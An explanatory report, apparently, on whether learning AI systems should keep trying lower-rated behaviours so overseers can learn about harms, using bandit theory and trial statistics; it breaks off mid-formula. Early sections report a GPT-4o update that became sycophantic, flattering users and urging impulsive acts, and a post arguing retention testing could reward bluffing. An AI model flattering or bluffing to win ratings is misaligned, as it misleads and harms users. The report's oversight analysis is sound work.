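# Should deployed AI systems keep trying worse behaviours so that overseers can learn?

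## The question and the terms it needs

Many deployed AI systems keep learning from their users. Such a system has several ways of answering the same request, records how users react to each, and shifts towards the ones that get better reactions. Most users benefit from this shift, but once the system drops a way of answering, it collects no new data on it, and anyone who later wants to know how it behaves has only old records. The question is whether such a system should keep using the options it rates lower so that the people responsible for it can keep learning about them, and if so, how often and on which users.

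Suppose users often ask an assistant whether two common medicines are safe together. The assistant can answer at once (the direct reply), or it can ask what else the person takes and whether they have any long-term illness before answering (the questioning reply). Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of direct replies and 78% of questioning ones (all the numbers in this example are invented). The gap is small, but nothing in the system keeps the lower-rated reply in use, and within a few weeks it has almost vanished. Then someone on the developer's safety staff asks how often the questioning reply causes harm. Some people may lose patience with the questions and take both medicines anyway. The records hold 5,000 questioning replies. If one questioning reply in 5,000 leads to harm, there is a 37% chance that the records contain no case of it.

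Real systems come close to this. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes training several versions of a language model on past data, then letting an algorithm choose which version answers each user during deployment. The algorithm scores the versions by how much users edit their responses. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding assistant that the company retrains on live user interactions, with a new version about every five hours. Retraining has a similar effect to choosing among fixed versions because each update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.

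In this report, each option is called a behaviour. A behaviour can be a style of reply, as in the medicine case, a whole model version, or a policy (a rule that maps requests to responses). An overseer is whoever has to judge and correct the system, such as the developer's safety staff, an outside auditor or a regulator. The system exploits when it uses the behaviour rated best on current data. It explores when it uses any other behaviour, whether or not the purpose is to learn.

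Randomisation means letting chance decide which behaviour a user gets, at odds somebody has set. Robertson, Lee and colleagues give the standard reasons for it in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020): it makes the groups comparable, reduces selection bias and provides a basis for statistical inference. Suppose cautious users mostly got the questioning reply, and rarely come to harm whatever they read. The questioning reply would then look safer than it is. Under randomisation, a user's caution would not affect which reply they got.

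### The bandit problem and Thompson's rule

The system's choice is an instance of the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which an algorithm has K arms to choose from and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and collects a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the algorithm.

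The algorithm observes only the reward of the arm it picked. Slivkins contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up by evening how all the others did. Like the algorithm, the assistant gets feedback only on the reply it gave, so a thumbs-up for a direct reply doesn't show what the same user would have thought of one that asked a question.

The usual yardstick is regret, the total outcome lost by not always using the best arm. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, μ* for the highest of these averages, and a_t for the arm picked in round t. Then

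$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Each questioning reply adds 0.02 to the assistant's regret, so 5,000 of them add up to a loss of 100 thumbs-up. Regret counts only ratings, so it includes harm only when the harm affects them, and it leaves out whatever an overseer learns.

Even by this standard, a system has to explore. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate, may try the 70% action first and succeed twice. Its estimate for the untried actions is still 50%, so it keeps choosing the 70% action, possibly forever.

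In 1933, William R. Thompson proposed a solution for the case of two medical treatments. A doctor would use the results so far to compute the probability that the second treatment is better than the first, then give the next patient the second treatment with that probability. Thompson's motive was ethical, and Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, quote his hope of saving "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

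The calculation starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r successes in n patients, belief about a treatment's true rate θ follows a Beta(r + 1, n − r + 1) distribution, a hump that sits near r/n and narrows as n grows. With π for these distributions, the probability Thompson needed is

$$P(\theta_2 > \theta_1 \mid \text{data}) = \int_0^1 \int_0^{\theta_2} \pi(\theta_1 \mid \text{data})\, \pi(\theta_2 \mid \text{data})\, d\theta_1\, d\theta_2.$$

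In practice, the algorithm draws one random value from each hump and uses the treatment with the higher value, which removes the need to solve the integral. This gives each treatment the right odds of being chosen, and it works for any number of options.

Russo and colleagues compare the rule with two simpler ones. One is greedy choice. The other, ε-greedy, makes the greedy choice most of the time and picks at random in a small fixed share of rounds. In their example the algorithm knows a lot about two actions and very little about a third:

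| Action | Tries | Successes | Greedy | Random rounds of ε-greedy | Thompson's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | always | one third | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | never | one third | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | never | one third | 0.18 |

Thompson's rule spends its exploration on action 3, which might still turn out best, and none on action 2, which almost certainly will not.

The same thing happens in the medicine case, but more slowly, because the two replies have similar approval rates. If the assistant has used each reply 1,000 times, with approval at 80% and 78%, the next user has about a 14% chance of getting the questioning reply. At 5,000 uses each, the chance is about 0.7%, and at 10,000 it is about one in 4,000.

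How fast this happens is partly a setting. Sokolova and colleagues describe a generalisation by Thall and Wathen that raises each option's probability of being best, p_k, to a power τ before turning the results back into odds:

$$r_k = \frac{p_k^{\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{\tau}}.$$

With two options, τ = 1 is Thompson's rule. τ = 0 is equal randomisation, where every option has the same odds whatever the results. As τ grows, the odds concentrate on the current leader. After 5,000 uses of each reply, lowering τ from 1 to ½ would raise the questioning reply's share from 0.7% to about 8%. Any scheme that changes the odds in response to results is called response-adaptive randomisation. It has been widely adopted in machine learning, but its use in medical trials is still disputed.

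### Three meanings of "worse"

So far, the questioning reply is worse only in the sense that it scores lower on the measure the system optimises. A behaviour can also be worse in the sense that experts agree it is inferior, though pharmacists might well think a reply that checks for other medicines first is better. A third sense is that the behaviour harms people.

Different meanings of "worse" conflicted in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions. Users who got the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update. The new model turned out to be sycophantic.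 It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The older version was safer, even though it was worse by the A/B test's measure. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout.

The measure could also be user retention rather than approval. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that companies probably judge A/B tests mainly by whether users come back. An assistant that admits "I don't know" might then score worse than one that bluffs, because the honest answer sends users to a competitor. This is mostly an inference from how the software industry works, and the post says such tests have probably not shaped models much so far.

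In this report, "worse" without qualification means rated lower on the measure being optimised. A behaviour that is worse in this sense may or may not also be inferior or harmful, and the overseer is often trying to find out whether it is.

### Exploration for the system and exploration for the overseer

A system that follows Thompson's rule explores to improve its own score, and it gradually stops exploring once the ranking of actions is clear. Russo and colleagues criticise ε-greedy for not "writing off" hopeless options such as action 2, and they are right if reward is all that matters. But the rounds in which ε-greedy tries action 2 are the only fresh data anyone would get on it.

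An overseer can still have an unanswered question long after the system has answered its own. In the medicine case, 5,000 uses of each reply are enough to make the ranking fairly clear but far too few to measure a harm that follows one reply in 5,000. If questioning replies stayed at 0.7% of the total, collecting another 5,000 would take about 700,000 requests, and their share would not stay constant. Best-arm identification, a branch of bandit theory, aims to find the best arm quickly and with confidence instead of keeping regret low, but it also stops once it has found that arm.

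The two kinds of exploration also differ in who benefits. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats ordinary exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, because only future users benefit when the system passes over the option that looks best now. When the system explores for an overseer, future users benefit only if the overseer acts on what the exploration reveals.

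One system can serve both purposes. *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) presents a service that combines exploration with logging, so that people can later use the log to estimate how a different policy would have done. For the medicine question, though, the log helps only if it includes records of harm as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The argument in four premises

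The case for keeping worse behaviours in use draws on bandit theory, trial ethics and the practice of AI developers. Nobody seems to have argued the whole of it for AI systems, so this is a reconstruction:

1. A system that keeps its regret low collects too little data on the behaviours it rates lower.
2. Overseers need those data to judge and correct the system.
3. No cheaper source supplies them.
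4. It is permissible to put the cost on users.

If all four hold, there is good reason for the system to keep exploring after exploration stops improving its own score, but they don't determine how much it should explore.

A theorem supports the first premise. With the most efficient methods, the number of times a clearly worse arm is used grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The premise would fail if differences among users produced enough exploration by accident. Raghavan and colleagues study a model in which the best action depends on features of the user and the options, and show that with enough variety in those features, a greedy algorithm does almost as well as any other. For instance, people with kidney disease might prefer the questioning reply, and the assistant would then keep using it for them, though their data may not reveal much about anyone else.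 The premise would also fail wherever the harm is common. If it occurs in one case in 50, the 5,000 old replies already contain about 100 cases.

Someone could challenge the second premise by showing that no decision depends on the answer. If the developer will never bring the questioning reply back, its harm rate may matter little in practice. It matters more if the overseer suspects that the wrong reply got the higher ratings, or needs something to compare the direct reply with. Developers do sometimes return to what they dropped, as in the GPT-4o case.

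Whether the third premise holds depends on the alternatives to live use, which include tests before release, simulated users, volunteers, and experts reading transcripts. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users willing to give direct feedback. If overseers could learn the same thing about a harm from these sources as from live use, the premise would be false for that harm. Cursor gives a reason to doubt that simulation can do this in general. It finds the person using its assistant much harder to simulate than the computer, and a simulated user introduces errors that real users do not.

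The fourth premise is moral. Someone could reject it because the possible harm is too grave, because the users have not agreed, or because the same people keep bearing the burden. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, raises the general worry about systems that experiment on people autonomously, and singles out transport and healthcare because large populations depend on them. *Fiduciary Bandits* (2019) goes further and argues that a system that explores must meet guarantees for each user separately. If that is right, no benefit to later users could justify giving someone less than the guarantee. Medicine has a related test, clinical equipoise, which is met when informed experts disagree about which treatment is better.

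How much exploration harms users also matters. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* reports a study in which more than 600 people chose a film with the help of five recommendation slots, of which researchers filled anywhere from none to all with random films. People noticed no significant difference with one or two random films, but with many they found the recommendations clearly less relevant and less helpful. An assistant usually gives one reply at a time, so a user who gets an exploratory reply has no others to choose from.

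## Why minimising regret leaves few observations of worse behaviours

The case for continuing to try worse behaviours assumes that a system with low regret collects too little data on them. Whether it collects too little depends on what an overseer wants to know. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985), Lai and Robbins showed precisely how little such a system collects.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

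Suppose each behaviour succeeds at its own fixed rate, θ* for the best one and θ for a worse one. Let N(T) be the number of times the system uses the worse behaviour in T rounds. Lai and Robbins proved that, for any method that reliably keeps regret low,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N(T)]}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\theta, \theta^*)}.$$

Here E[N(T)] is the average number of times the system uses the worse behaviour in T rounds, and ln T is the natural logarithm of T. The "lim inf" means that the bound applies in the long run. The ratio on the left can be small at first, but it eventually stays above any number smaller than the value on the right. Over a long run, the system therefore has to use the worse behaviour at least roughly ln T / KL times on average.

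KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the outcomes of the worse behaviour differ from those of the best one. When the outcomes are successes and failures,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta, \theta^*) = \theta \ln\frac{\theta}{\theta^*} + (1-\theta)\ln\frac{1-\theta}{1-\theta^*}.$$

KL is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. It also measures the average evidence from one use. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under θ to its probability under θ*, and average over outcomes when the true rate is θ. After m uses, the data are typically about e^(m·KL) times as probable under θ as under θ*. With m = ln T / KL, that factor is T. So over a million rounds, a regret-optimal system keeps returning to a worse behaviour until the evidence that the behaviour is worse than the best one is about a million to one.

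The proof shows why the evidence has to be so strong by comparing the actual world with one in which the worse behaviour is slightly better than the favourite. In that other world, a system that dropped the behaviour after a run of bad luck would lose a little in almost every later round, so its total loss would grow in proportion to T. To keep average regret low there, it must make this mistake no more than about one time in T. Because the system doesn't know which world it is in, it has to keep using the behaviour in the actual world too, until the behaviour's results would have only about a one-in-T chance of arising in the other world.

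The theorem covers methods whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the true rates are. It would be false without that condition, because a system that always used the same behaviour would have no regret if that behaviour happened to be best, and it would never try another. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) calls methods that meet the condition "uniformly fast convergent" and reviews versions of the bound for more general kinds of outcome.

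A regret-optimal method can't use a worse behaviour much more often than this minimum, because every further use adds to its regret. Lai and Robbins also built a rule that reaches the minimum. The rule keeps track of a leader, the behaviour with the highest estimated success rate among those it has used often, and considers the others in turn. For each one, it computes an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest success rate that is still plausible given the data, and uses the behaviour only if this bound is at least as high as the leader's estimate. The bound rises slowly while a behaviour sits unused, so each one is tried again at longer and longer intervals. Thompson's rule is optimal in the same sense, as Qin and Russo note in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024).

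### A million conversations

Suppose an assistant has two behaviours, A and B, and will hold a million conversations. A succeeds in 90% of them and B in 85% (these numbers are also invented). Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.85, 0.90) = 0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.90} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.10} \approx 0.01224, \qquad \frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{0.01224} \approx 1{,}129.$$

A regret-optimal system uses B in about 1,129 conversations, or one in 900, and loses about 56 successes by doing so. These figures are approximate because the theorem describes the limit as the number of conversations grows. However, Ren and Zhang (2024) prove regret bounds for finite runs with the same leading constant in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*.

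The 1,129 uses of B are a reasonable sample for estimating its success rate. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,129), about 1.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points either way.

The 1,129 uses of B are too few to reliably reveal a rare harm. If B causes serious harm in one conversation in 10,000, the expected number of cases is 0.11, and there is an 89% chance that the records contain none. An overseer who finds no cases can still draw a weak conclusion with the rule of three. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of no cases in n uses is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so n uses without a case rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/n. With 1,129 uses the limit is about 1 in 376, so finding no cases would be compatible with a harm rate more than 26 times the true one.

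Waiting longer adds few observations of B, because the number of uses grows with the logarithm of the number of conversations. Going from a million conversations to a billion adds only about 565 uses. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 uses of B without harm, and a regret-optimal system would need about 10^159 conversations to reach that number.

The wider the gap between the behaviours, the fewer uses the system needs to be sure of it. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates of B, with A still at 0.90:

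| Success rate of B | Uses of B in a million | Successes lost | 95% margin on B's success rate | Harm rates that a clean record rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.89 | 25,600 | 256 | ±0.4 points | above 1 in 8,500 |
| 0.85 | 1,129 | 56 | ±2 points | above 1 in 376 |
| 0.70 | 90 | 18 | ±9 points | above 1 in 30 |
| 0.50 | 27 | 11 | ±19 points | above 1 in 9 |

Overseers therefore know least about the behaviours with the worst ratings. This makes sense for the system, since 27 uses are plenty to show that a behaviour with a 50% success rate is not the best. But overseers may care much more about those behaviours, because a lower-rated behaviour can be safer, as the older version of GPT-4o was.

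The earlier medicine example falls between the first two rows. With approval rates of 80% and 78%, a regret-optimal system would use the questioning reply about 11,300 times in a million requests. If that reply harms one person in 5,000, the records would contain about two cases of harm. That might raise a suspicion, but it is too few to estimate the rate.

Some common methods explore more than the minimum. UCB1 adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to each behaviour's average, where n is the number of times that behaviour has been used and t is the total number of uses, and picks the behaviour with the highest total. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026), Wang, Chen and Lu approximate such a method by assuming that it keeps these totals equal. In the example with rates of 0.90 and 0.85, their approximation gives about 9,000 uses of B, and so about 450 fewer successes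 than always using A. If none of those uses caused harm, overseers could rule out harm rates above about 1 in 3,000, which is better but still well short of 1 in 10,000. Choosing behaviours based on past results also biases the averages slightly downwards, but Wang and colleagues find that for a clearly worse behaviour this bias is small compared with the uncertainty from having so few observations.

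### The trade-off between regret and estimation error

An overseer could simply ask for more uses of B. With two behaviours, the price is easy to work out. If the gap between them is Δ, then m uses of the worse one cost R = Δm in regret. The standard error of its success rate is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. Substituting m = R/Δ gives

$$\text{standard error} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{R}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{R} = \sigma\sqrt{\Delta}.$$

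The right-hand side doesn't depend on how often the system uses B, so halving the error takes four times the regret. In the example, shrinking the margin from 2 points to 1 would take about 4,500 uses of B and result in about 226 fewer successes.

This calculation assumes that the overseer uses an ordinary average, and a cleverer estimator might conceivably escape the trade-off. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, proved that none can. For every way of choosing behaviours and every way of estimating the gap between two of them,

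$$\max_{\nu}\; \Big[\, e_\nu(n)\,\sqrt{R_\nu(n)}\, \Big] = \Omega(1).$$

Here ν is a possible world, meaning one set of reward distributions for the behaviours. R_ν(n) is the regret after n rounds in that world, and e_ν(n) is the average absolute error in the estimated gap. Ω(1) means the product stays above some positive constant however large n becomes. The theorem covers worlds in which the gap does not shrink as n grows.

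The theorem takes the maximum over all worlds because an estimator that always reported a gap of 5 points would, without any data, have no error in a world where the gap was 5 points. It would fail in other worlds. Since the theorem concerns only the worst case, a particular design could still do well in a particular world.

The theorem still allows both regret and error to be tolerable in a long experiment, but it limits how fast the error can fall for a given growth in regret. If regret grows only as fast as ln n, the worst-case error can't shrink faster than 1/√(ln n). At that pace, extending the example from a million conversations to a billion would narrow the margin on B from about 2.1 points to 1.7.

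The proof, in Simchi-Levi and Wang's *Online Appendix for "Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design"*, again compares two worlds. Rewards are either +1 or −1. Behaviour A has the same average reward in both worlds and is the best behaviour in both. Behaviour B's average reward is ξ below A's in the first world and ξ + 2φ below it in the second, where φ is a small number chosen later.

Using A reveals nothing about which world is real, so all the evidence comes from uses of B. In the first world the system uses B exactly R/ξ times on average, because each use costs ξ in regret. Each use contributes at most 16φ²/3 to the KL divergence between the two possible sets of records. Standard inequalities then show that any test for telling the worlds apart gives the wrong answer, in at least one of them, with a probability of at least

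$$\frac12\left[1 - \sqrt{\frac{8\varphi^2 R}{3\xi}}\,\right].$$

An estimate within φ of the true gap would reveal which world was real. So in at least one world, the estimate is off by φ or more with at least this probability. Setting φ = √(3ξ/32R) makes the square root in the formula ½ and the probability ¼, so the average error is at least φ/4. Multiplying by √R gives about 0.077√ξ, which is constant for a given gap.

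### The Pareto frontier

A design is Pareto optimal if no other design improves on its error or its regret without worsening the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that such designs achieve. Simchi-Levi and Wang show that a design is on the frontier if its worst-case product of error and the square root of regret stays bounded, ignoring logarithmic factors. A regret-optimal method is near one end of the frontier, and equal randomisation is at the other. Equal randomisation is therefore no more wasteful in this sense than the regret-optimal method, since it gives up reward for accuracy.

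Their own design can reach the points in between. It first identifies the best behaviour by dropping the others as evidence against them builds up. It then keeps using each dropped behaviour in round t with a probability proportional to 1/t^α, where α is a setting between 0 and 1. With two behaviours and a probability of 1/(2t^α), α = 0 gives equal randomisation. Over a million rounds, α = ½ gives about 1,000 extra uses of the dropped behaviour, and α = 1 gives about 7.

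Simchi-Levi and Wang tested the design in 1,000 simulated experiments of 1,000 rounds each. One behaviour gave rewards between 0.6 and 1, and the other between −1 and −0.6. As α rose, regret fell and the final estimates of the gap between their rewards varied more. A method based on upper confidence bounds had the lowest regret, and equal randomisation gave the most precise estimates. The gap in these simulations was very large, so they are a weak guide to behaviours that differ only slightly.

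*Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) extends the result by dropping the assumption of a fixed gap, and shows that the bound grows with the square root of the number of options. A system with sixteen behaviours would face a bound about 2.8 times higher than a system with two. The paper's setting also lets one person's treatment affect other people. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar frontier in that setting even when an adversary sets the rewards. The journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* adds a design for experiments that can change the odds only a few times, which matters for any developer that updates a model in large batches.

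The trade-off can disappear when the best behaviour also provides information about the others. *The Revenue Cost of Inference in Online Assortment Optimization* (Zuo and Qin, 2025) studies a shop that chooses which products to display and wants to compare displays it seldom uses. If the most profitable displays already provide information on everything the comparison depends on, the shop can make the comparison without losing revenue. If a product never appears in them, the shop has to use less profitable displays to find out how appealing that product is.

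The same distinction applies to the medicine example. The direct reply and the questioning reply may rest on the same medical knowledge, so records of either would show an error in that knowledge. But only records of the questioning reply can reveal the harm to people who lose patience with the questions and take both medicines anyway, however many direct replies are recorded.

More detailed feedback also helps. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies systems that choose several actions at once, and compares feedback on the whole combination with feedback on each part. Feedback on each part makes the estimates more accurate, while regret stays of the same order. An assistant that collected separate ratings for its question and its eventual answer might learn more from each exploratory reply than one that collected a single thumbs-up.

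### Choosing a point on the frontier

A Pareto frontier leaves open which point to choose. One way to choose is to combine error and regret into a single quantity and minimise it. Lin, Ham and Bojinov do this in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026). For N rounds in which the system uses behaviour i a total of m_i times, their objective is

$$J = \lambda \sum_i \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}_i} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i m_i.$$

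MSE_i is the mean squared error of the estimated reward for behaviour i, so its square root is in the same units as the reward. The second sum is the average regret per round, and Δ_i is the gap between behaviour i and the best one. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the error counts.

Lin and colleagues show that, when the true gaps and variances are known, the best share of traffic for a worse behaviour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3). The number of times that behaviour is used therefore grows as N^(2/3), far faster than a logarithm. The minimum value of the objective also falls as N^(−1/3).

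A simplified version shows where the exponent comes from. Give error and regret equal weight and ignore the error for A, since the system has plenty of data on it. With m uses of B, the quantity to minimise is

$$f(m) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m} + \frac{\Delta m}{N}.$$

The first term falls as m grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\sigma}{2m^{3/2}} = \frac{\Delta}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \left(\frac{\sigma N}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3}.$$

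In the example, σ = √(0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 0.357, Δ = 0.05 and N is a million. The result is about 23,000 uses of B, or 2.3% of traffic, which is 20 times the regret-optimal number. These uses result in about 1,170 fewer successes and narrow the margin of error on B's success rate to less than half a percentage point. With a billion conversations, the share would fall to about 0.23%, but the number of uses would rise to 2.3 million.

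A real system doesn't know the gaps and variances in advance, but Lin and colleagues propose three methods that reach the same N^(−1/3) rate without them. The simplest explores in round t with a probability proportional to t^(−1/3) and otherwise follows a standard algorithm such as Thompson's rule. The second uses the data so far to set the constant in front of t^(−1/3). The third keeps recalculating the best shares, which generally gave the best results in simulations but takes more computing.

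The same paper also considers the case where accuracy is the only aim. The best plan is then to use each behaviour in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example, this would mean using B in 54% of conversations, because its results vary more than A's. An adaptive system can learn these proportions as it goes, so the shortage of data on B comes from adapting to raise the success rate, not from adaptation itself.

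The figure of 2.3% depends on weighing error and regret equally. This treats one extra percentage point of standard error as being as bad as a one-point fall in the average success rate, which means 10,000 lost successes over a million conversations. There is no mathematical reason to prefer this weighting to any other. If error counts ten times as much, the best share rises to about 11%. If it counts a tenth as much, the share falls to about 0.5%. If it counts roughly a hundredth as much, the best number of uses is close to the regret-optimal system's 1,129. Choosing the weight is a value judgement about how much knowledge is worth to overseers and how much users should give up for it, and it depends partly on how many future users stand to benefit.

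The calculation above concerns B's success rate. For a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the standard deviation is only about 0.01, and the same formula gives about 2,150 uses, far fewer than before. The standard error would then be about 1 in 4,600, or about twice the harm rate. The formula allows an error this large because it gives 0.02 percentage points of harm no more weight than 0.02 percentage points of success. An overseer who cares about serious harm would have to weight errors in the harm rate much more heavily.

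Another option is to decide what overseers need to learn and then calculate how many uses that takes. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 uses without harm, or 3% of a million conversations. Users would have 898,500 successes instead of 900,000, a difference that few of them would notice. But if the harm rate really is 1 in 10,000, those uses would harm about three people.

### What regret-optimal data can settle

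In a stable world, a system that minimises regret still collects enough data to decide which behaviour does better on the measure it optimises. In the example, the 1,129 uses of B would put its measured success rate nearly five standard errors below A's, because the method keeps using B until the ranking is clear.

A developer who wants to stop experimenting and settle on one option can wait a long time to learn which is best, because regret-minimising methods send so little traffic to the alternatives that evidence against close competitors builds up slowly. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) studies the resulting trade-off between low regret and reliably finding the best option.

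Qin and Russo found that a modest change to Thompson's rule largely solves this problem. Their algorithm, top-two Thompson sampling, draws a leader in the usual way, then keeps drawing until it gets a different option, the challenger. It uses the leader with a fixed probability β and the challenger otherwise. In a simulation with six options and a population of 100 million, lowering β made the experiment much shorter and barely changed total regret. However, this mainly helps overseers learn about behaviours that are close to the best, because the algorithm gives most of its extra trials to options that could plausibly be the best. A behaviour with a 50% success rate would still get very few trials.

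The data are enough to rank the behaviours on the optimised measure, but not to answer an overseer's other questions. This is clearest for outcomes that the measure leaves out, such as harm. The number of times the system uses B depends on how far B's success rate is from A's, not on how often B causes harm.

Overseers would learn even less about small groups of users. If 1% of users have kidney disease, only about 11 of the 1,129 uses would involve them. Overseers might be certain which behaviour is better overall and still not know which is better for these users.

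The data may also be too few to show how much worse a behaviour is. Suppose an overseer would accept a loss of up to 4 points in the success rate in return for a safer assistant. The measured gap of 5 points, with a margin of 2, would not settle whether B's loss is within that limit. Four times as many uses would probably settle it, but minimising regret does not require them.

If success rates change over time, old records also lose their value. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that current effects can then be estimated up to a threshold of precision with essentially no extra regret, but that greater precision requires more frequent exploration and more regret.

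Finally, an overseer may have to withdraw the best-rated behaviour, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and choose a replacement from the others. Suppose the assistant also has a behaviour C with a success rate of 84%. A regret-optimal system would use C about 800 times in a million conversations. The true difference between B and C is 1 point, but the standard error of the measured difference would be about 1.7 points, so the records would have a substantial chance of ranking them the wrong way round. While A was available, comparing B and C more precisely would not have reduced the system's regret.

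## Drawing valid conclusions from data the system chose to collect

Overseers may have few records of a worse behaviour, and those records are also an unusual sample, because the system decided when to stop collecting them based on the results. An overseer who analyses them like data from an ordinary experiment can get the wrong answer, even with many records.

### How an unlucky start distorts the average

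Suppose behaviours A and B each succeed half the time. The system tries each of them once, then gives a third user whichever did better, or A if they tied. B's record can turn out in four ways:

| First try of B | First try of A | Third user | Probability | B's final average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fails | either | gets A | 1/2 | 0% |
| succeeds | succeeds | gets A | 1/4 | 100% |
| succeeds | fails | gets B, which succeeds | 1/8 | 100% |
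| succeeds | fails | gets B, which fails | 1/8 | 50% |

B's expected average is 43.75%, although its true success rate is 50%, because later tries can correct a lucky start but not an unlucky one. If B's first try fails, the system never tries it again, so its average stays at 0%. If the first try succeeds, the system sometimes tries B again, and a failure then lowers the average.

The example comes from *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017), which proves that the problem is general. The proof assumes that a better record never makes the system less likely to choose a behaviour, and that when the system passes over a behaviour, that behaviour's record doesn't affect which other one it picks. Greedy choice, ε-greedy and Thompson's rule all meet these conditions. A behaviour's average recorded result is then, in expectation, lower than its true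 average whenever the number of times it is used depends on its own results. This can happen even to the best behaviour.

Robertson and colleagues give a formula for the size of the error. If N is the number of times the system uses a behaviour, p its true success rate and p̂ its average in the records, then

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat p) - p = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N, \hat p)}{\mathbb{E}(N)}.$$

The covariance is positive when a behaviour gets more use after good results. The formula holds because each use succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, so the expected number of successes, E(N p̂), equals p E(N).

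The same reasoning applies to outcomes that the system doesn't optimise, such as harm. If people give a thumbs-down when a reply harms them, the system tends to drop a behaviour after a run of harm, so the records tend to overstate its harm rate. But people may like a flattering reply that harms them. A flattering behaviour that happened to do little harm at first would then get lower ratings and less use, so its records would tend to understate the harm.

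### How large the bias is

For a clearly worse behaviour, the bias is small. In the earlier example, where UCB1 used B about 9,000 times, the formula from Wang and colleagues gives a bias of about 0.05 percentage points, compared with a standard error of about 0.4 points.

The bias matters more when several behaviours tie for best, because chance results then have a large effect on how often the system uses each one. Wang and colleagues consider a test of whether one of three tied behaviours has a success rate below a required level. With 1,000 rounds, the test raises a false alarm about 6.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and with 10,000 rounds it still does so about 6.6% of the time. A test for a rate above the required level raises too few false alarms. In a two-sided test, the two errors largely cancel.

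Thompson's rule can cause larger errors. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulated a version of it with three behaviours. The average for the worst behaviour was furthest from its true value when the gaps between the behaviours were small, because the system usually tried that behaviour for a while and then dropped it. With small gaps or none, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

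Ordinary confidence intervals work if each behaviour's share of use settles near a value predictable in advance. Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* that no method can have both a strong form of this stability and the best possible growth rate for worst-case regret, √T. Their method is stable, and its regret is higher by a factor that grows only as a power of log T.

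### Inverse-probability weighting

Off-policy evaluation means using records collected under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. The basic tool is inverse-probability weighting. For each conversation t, the system records the behaviour it used, the outcome Y_t and the probability e_t(B) that it would choose B. To estimate B's success rate, an analyst takes the conversations that used B, divides each outcome by the recorded probability, adds up the results and divides by T, the number of all conversations, including those that used A:

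$$\hat Q(B) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{B \text{ used in } t\}}{e_t(B)}\, Y_t.$$

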